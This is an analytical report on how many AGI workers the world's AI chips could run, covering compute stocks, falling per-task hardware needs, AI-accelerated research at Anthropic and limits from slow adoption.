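Chips were scarce again in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI buying computing as fast as they could. In November, its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still reported that demand exceeded supply. So there was no large stock of idle GPUs, and new copies of an AGI would have had to displace other work.

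Anthropic's experience shows how quickly that can happen. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reportedly planned to raise its quarterly spending on computing from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the second quarter. Part of the new capacity came from a competitor, xAI, which agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion per year. Anthropic may have paid a large premium, but it didn't have to wait for anyone to build a cluster of that size.

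Use of AI has also grown faster than the hardware. Users sent ChatGPT 451 million messages per day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later, nearly six times as many. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold per year over that period, and the world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025. Message counts and revenue are imperfect measures of use, since a chat takes far less computing than a day of agent work. Still, the pace of construction did not determine how fast these products spread.

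### How many replicas the world's chips could hold

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from about 16 million three months earlier. New chips take time to install, so between 12 and 16 million were probably running. Sales are growing about 2.5-fold per year, so the total sold may be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this the leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. If each H100-equivalent counts as one GPU, the numbers of replicas are:

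| GPUs per replica | Replicas on all 20 million | Replicas on OpenAI's 1.74 million | Instances per replica for OpenAI to run a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 278,000 | 24,000 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,740 | 570 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 174 | 5,700 |

Even at 10,000 GPUs per replica, OpenAI could have run a million workers if each replica served 5,700 instances. DeepSeek's 320-GPU decoding unit had room for about 8,000, so serving thousands of instances at once is not unusual for today's models. If each replica could serve only one worker, OpenAI would have had 174 workers and the whole world 2,000, and the argument for slow deployment would be correct.

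H100-equivalents are only a rough guide to how many replicas would fit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines them by peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. Newer chips also have better memory and faster links. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

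The existing chips are also scattered across many sites. Epoch AI's database of 86 large sites covers about 44 percent of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest may be in smaller clusters, which could run copies that need 72 GPUs each but perhaps not copies that need 10,000.

A developer would have to take even its own chips away from other work to run AGIs on them. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and running models for users. Giving the research half to AGI workers would stop other research, although the AGIs might do that research themselves. Using the other half would cut off about a billion users, unless the AGI served them instead. Final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the developer could use more GPUs than the final run did.

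More chips would have to come from other companies. The five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller companies' models, image and video generators, biology software and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total. A developer could therefore obtain a large share by making deals with a few companies. If OpenAI had gone from roughly 10 percent of the world's AI computing to half, it would have had five times as many AI workers. At 2025's rate of growth, the world's total takes about 18 months to grow fivefold.

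*Counting AGIs* doubts that a developer could rent so much. Competitors would be trying to buy the same chips, and a government that controlled the AGI might not allow it to run in ordinary commercial data centres. Google and Meta would also have to be willing to give up chips that their own AI labs and advertising businesses depend on. The developer could get some of these chips by paying a very high price, as Anthropic did, but it could not count on getting most of the world's stock.

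The post also describes an "AI coldsnap", in which progress stalls just after the first AGI appears. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off the supply of new chips for years. The existing chips would then limit how many AGIs could run for a long time, and a developer whose system needed 10,000 GPUs per worker could not add new chips to run more workers.

Existing chips could not run enough AGIs to do all the world's office work. At Milkweed's figure of half an H100 per worker, 20 million H100-equivalents could run 40 million AGI workers, but the world has about a billion human knowledge workers. Matching them would take 500 million H100-equivalents, about ten times the likely stock at the end of 2026. A company could therefore put millions of AGIs to work without building anything, but at this efficiency, replacing most knowledge workers would have to wait for new factories and data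 centres.

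## How quickly the hardware requirement falls

An AGI that needed half an H100 per worker at launch would soon need less. While companies build new factories and data centres, researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips. Estimates of this improvement range from less than twofold to more than tenfold a year.

### Why a given ability comes to need fewer chips

Lowering the precision of a model's weights is the simplest way to reduce the number of GPUs it needs. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the recommended replica of Qwen3.8 from 24 GPUs to 8. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists lower precision among six causes of a thousandfold fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score between late 2021 and late 2024. But developers can't repeat this many times, because a model that already uses 4 bits per weight could shrink by at most another factor of four, to one bit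 per weight.

In distillation, a large model answers an enormous number of questions and a small model trains to imitate it. The small model often learns from the probability the large one assigns to every possible next token. This teaches it more than the correct answer alone because it includes the tokens that were nearly right. A model with a tenth of the weights needs about a tenth of the memory and arithmetic, though it has less room for rare facts. The developer of a first AGI could start distilling it as soon as it was finished.

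Sparser models, such as those with a mixture-of-experts design, need less computation but not less memory, so each instance is cheaper to run but the minimum hardware needed to hold one copy stays the same. DeepSeek's design uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) counts as an 18-fold cut in computation.

Better training data and methods can give a small model abilities that once required a large one, but these gains arrive unevenly. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72 percent of the measured gains in training efficiency (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If progress continues to come in a few large steps, the amount of hardware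 a first AGI needs might fall sharply in its first year or hardly at all.

Faster hardware also lowers the requirement, but more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as it did the year before.

### Measured rates

The fastest recent estimate comes from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold per year, with declines of 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

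One of their examples is a drop in cost far above the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports a similar but less precise comparison from Anthropic, which says that its cheaper Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1, another 2026 model, on many tasks.

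The price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that nobody else sells. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the number of chips needed falls more slowly than the price.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) try to separate these effects in *The Price of Progress*. They find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove most of the effect of profit margins, they look only at open models, which any cloud company can offer. They then divide by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a fall of about threefold per year due to better software and models. This estimate is very uncertain. For GPQA Diamond, the 90 percent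 range is 1.5- to 6.8-fold per year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower rate. It uses 21,024 posted prices to estimate what a given level of ability costs across the whole market, and finds that the price per token fell about 40 percent per year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the fall came in two months when important new models arrived, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but had too little data to rule out a large one.

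The estimates differ partly because Zhu follows typical list prices, while the other two follow the cheapest model that can do the job. The owner of an AGI would presumably run the cheapest version that worked well enough, so the faster rates are more relevant. List prices in 2026 also reflect the shortage of chips. GPU rents are up about 30 percent, so the number of chips needed per token could have fallen by about 23 percent even if the price per token stayed constant.

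Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold per year, because the models are larger and produce longer chains of reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, which raises the cost of every task. Epoch AI replies that this extra cost may not last, because the cost of any given ability falls so quickly. Both could be right about a first AGI, which might be very expensive to run at launch and much cheaper a year later.

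Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has some evidence that progress doesn't depend only on spending more. When it counted only the tasks that models completed for less than a set fraction of the cost of human work, the length of task they could handle doubled about every three months, even under the strictest limit. But models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length, which would make them look more affordable than they are.

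### How long before it fits on one consumer GPU

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single consumer GPU trailed the best models of any size by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA and a ranking by users. A copy of the study on Longterm Wiki gives a gap of 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500 and could run models with up to 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the gap on real work may be longer.

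If the same gap applied to AGI, a version for one gaming card would appear within a year of the first system, well under the three years that Byrnes allows. But the gap could be longer if the first system were larger. Lockwood estimates that OpenAI's models of that period ran on between 8 and 120 GPUs, and a first AGI that needed a thousand would have to shrink much more to fit on one card.

Epoch AI found that open models of any size were four months behind the closed frontier in the first half of 2026. Its *Data Insights* reports that they trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. This affects deployment because anyone with enough hardware can run an open model. Once an open model matched the first AGI, the number of copies would no longer depend on how many chips the original developer could obtain.

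### What benchmarks miss

A small model can match a large one on a science exam without being able to replace it at work. Exams have short questions with answers that are easy to check, so developers can train for them, sometimes at the expense of other skills. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's benchmark index.

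Benchmark costs also leave out much of the cost of useful work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article listed the costs of failed attempts, software to check the results and a person to approve them, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year. Another noted that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which may explain part of the fall in prices.

These problems are worse for AGI than for most products, because the definition requires an AGI to be able to do nearly all intellectual work. A distilled copy that kept 95 percent of the original's skills might pass every popular test and still not qualify as AGI. It could still be very useful, because a company could give it routine jobs and keep the full AGI for the rest, which would free a lot of hardware.

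### A simple model of deployment

The number of AGI workers is still the number of chips available divided by the chips each worker needs, but both now change with time:

*N* = *C* × (*r* × *f*)<sup>*t*</sup> / *h*

*C* is the developer's stock of chips at the start, in H100-equivalents, and *r* is the factor by which it grows each year. *h* is the number of H100-equivalents per instance at the start, and *f* is the factor by which that number falls each year. *t* is the time in years.

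Suppose the developer sets aside 1 million H100-equivalents, which is less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A cautious assumption is that computing capacity grows 2.5-fold per year, since the total has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and if that continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

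The price estimates must be adjusted before they can be used for *f*, because they include gains from faster hardware that *r* already counts. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents in *r*, and it also lowers the price of computing. Dividing the 13-fold fall in price by the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware removes this double counting and leaves 10. Using 13 instead would make the number of workers 1.7 times too high after two years.

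The slow rate is 1.3-fold, which is Zhu's 1.7-fold fall after the same adjustment. The middle rate is the threefold fall that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software. The fast rate of 10 is probably too high for a sustained fall in the number of chips needed, because it counts shrinking profit margins as software improvements.

The table shows how many workers the developer could run after 24 months:

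| H100s per worker at the start | Workers at the start | More chips only | Slow fall (1.3× a year) | Middle (3×) | Fast fall (10×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 million | 25 million | 42 million | 225 million | 2.5 billion |
| 10 | 100,000 | 625,000 | 1.1 million | 5.6 million | 63 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,250 | 11,000 | 56,000 | 625,000 |

The column for more chips only shows the result we would expect if the argument for slow deployment were right. If the hardware requirement falls slowly, that column is not far off, because better software less than doubles the number of workers in two years. If the requirement falls at the middle or fast rate, software adds more workers than construction does.

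The starting requirement matters just as much. An AGI that needs a quarter of a GPU per worker is a mass product from the first day at any of these rates. One that needs 1,000 GPUs per worker would take 7.5 years to reach a million workers through construction alone. If the requirement also fell, it would take 5.9 years at the slow rate, 3.4 at the middle rate and 2.1 at the fast rate.

Most employers would not want the 1,000-GPU version at first, because it would cost about $2,000 per hour, 20 times as much as a software engineer at $100. The full fall in price applies here, since the comparison is about money rather than chips. If the price fell 13-fold per year, the AGI would reach $100 per hour in 14 months, but at Zhu's rate it would take almost six years.

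The model assumes that the developer uses every improvement to run more copies of the same AGI. The developer might instead build a smarter system that needs just as much hardware, as companies have usually done so far. The developer's share of the world's chips could also rise or fall quickly.

The world's capacity for running agents has grown faster than its stock of H100-equivalents. The difference comes from better memory and links, which have already helped to lower prices, so including it in *r* would again risk double counting.

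Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since agents can work around the clock, those on frontier models would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The low end of both ranges is for Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are not equally capable, but comparing them shows how much the choice of model can affect the number of agents the same chips can run.

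### Whether an AGI would speed this up

An AGI could work on its own efficiency by writing faster code for the chips, designing sparser successors and training smaller models to imitate it. Each improvement would free hardware for more AGIs to continue the research.

AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

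According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI use but considers that number very uncertain. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the public version.

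METR measured gains in ability, but deployment depends on how much hardware a fixed level of ability requires. The two are related because a method that makes a model of a given size smarter often lets a smaller model match the old one. If a first AGI doubled the pace of software progress, the middle rate would rise from 3-fold to 9-fold per year. In the 1,000-GPU case, the developer would then have about 500,000 workers after two years instead of 56,000.

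The main reason for doubt is that AI researchers need chips as well as ideas. They have to test most new methods by training models, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same clusters. A researcher at METR (2026) guessed in July that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research, because their experiments would still need computing power. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at up to 12-fold, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

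*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In its main model, researchers substitute easily for chips, and AI could keep speeding up its own development. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, researchers are almost no substitute for chips, and progress can't accelerate much without more hardware. The available data are too limited to decide between the two models.

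Past progress gives some support to the second model. One well-known estimate is that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds the gain could be as low as 20-fold for very small models. If the benefits of the best new methods appear only at large scale, a researcher with a small cluster may overlook them.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. This evidence is more recent than the economic models and comes from inside a leading company, but it covers only one company and one year.

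Getting an AGI to run on less hardware may also take fewer chips than making it smarter. Engineers can test a new way of rounding the weights, or faster code for the processor, on a single replica. Distillation requires a training run, but for a smaller model. A chip shortage would therefore probably slow efforts to build a better AGI more than efforts to run the existing one on less hardware.

An AGI that needed 1,000 GPUs per worker would still have a slow start. A million GPUs could run 1,000 AGI researchers, but that would leave none for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing that runs AI researchers and the computing for their experiments as separate bottlenecks, and here the two would compete for the same GPUs. If each researcher needed only a quarter of a GPU, 100,000 of them could run on 25,000 GPUs, leaving the other 975,000 for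 experiments.

Today's models still mainly assist with this research. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. By his summary, one of them is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in October with InnovationEval, a benchmark of AI research. An AGI would by definition be better at this, so AI could probably achieve more than the current doubling.

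Developers might also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to voluntarily slow their work on frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

### Whether chips would be the tightest limit

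Even with plenty of chips, companies might not find work for millions of AGIs quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving fast, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. A company has to decide which jobs to hand over, give the AI access to its records, check the results and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

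The need to check AGI work could by itself limit deployment. If every ten hours of AGI work needed one hour of human review, a million AGIs working around the clock would require more than 400,000 full-time reviewers. AGIs could review each other's work, but only where customers, courts and regulators accepted that.

Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that how much poorer countries benefit from cheap AI will depend on institutions, infrastructure and skills.

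So far, chips have been the tighter limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Adoption can also be very quick inside the companies that build AI. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling about every month. But this demand is for a few kinds of work that suit today's models, and Epoch AI considers it an open question whether anyone will want hundreds of millions of agents.

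Whether chip supply or slow adoption by employers limited a first AGI more would depend on how many GPUs each AI worker needed. If each needed a quarter of a GPU, a developer with 1 million GPUs could offer 4 million workers immediately, and most employers would probably take longer to reorganise than the developer would to find more chips. If each needed 1,000 GPUs, the developer could run only 1,000 workers and could use them all in its own laboratories, so slow adoption would hardly matter for the first year or two.
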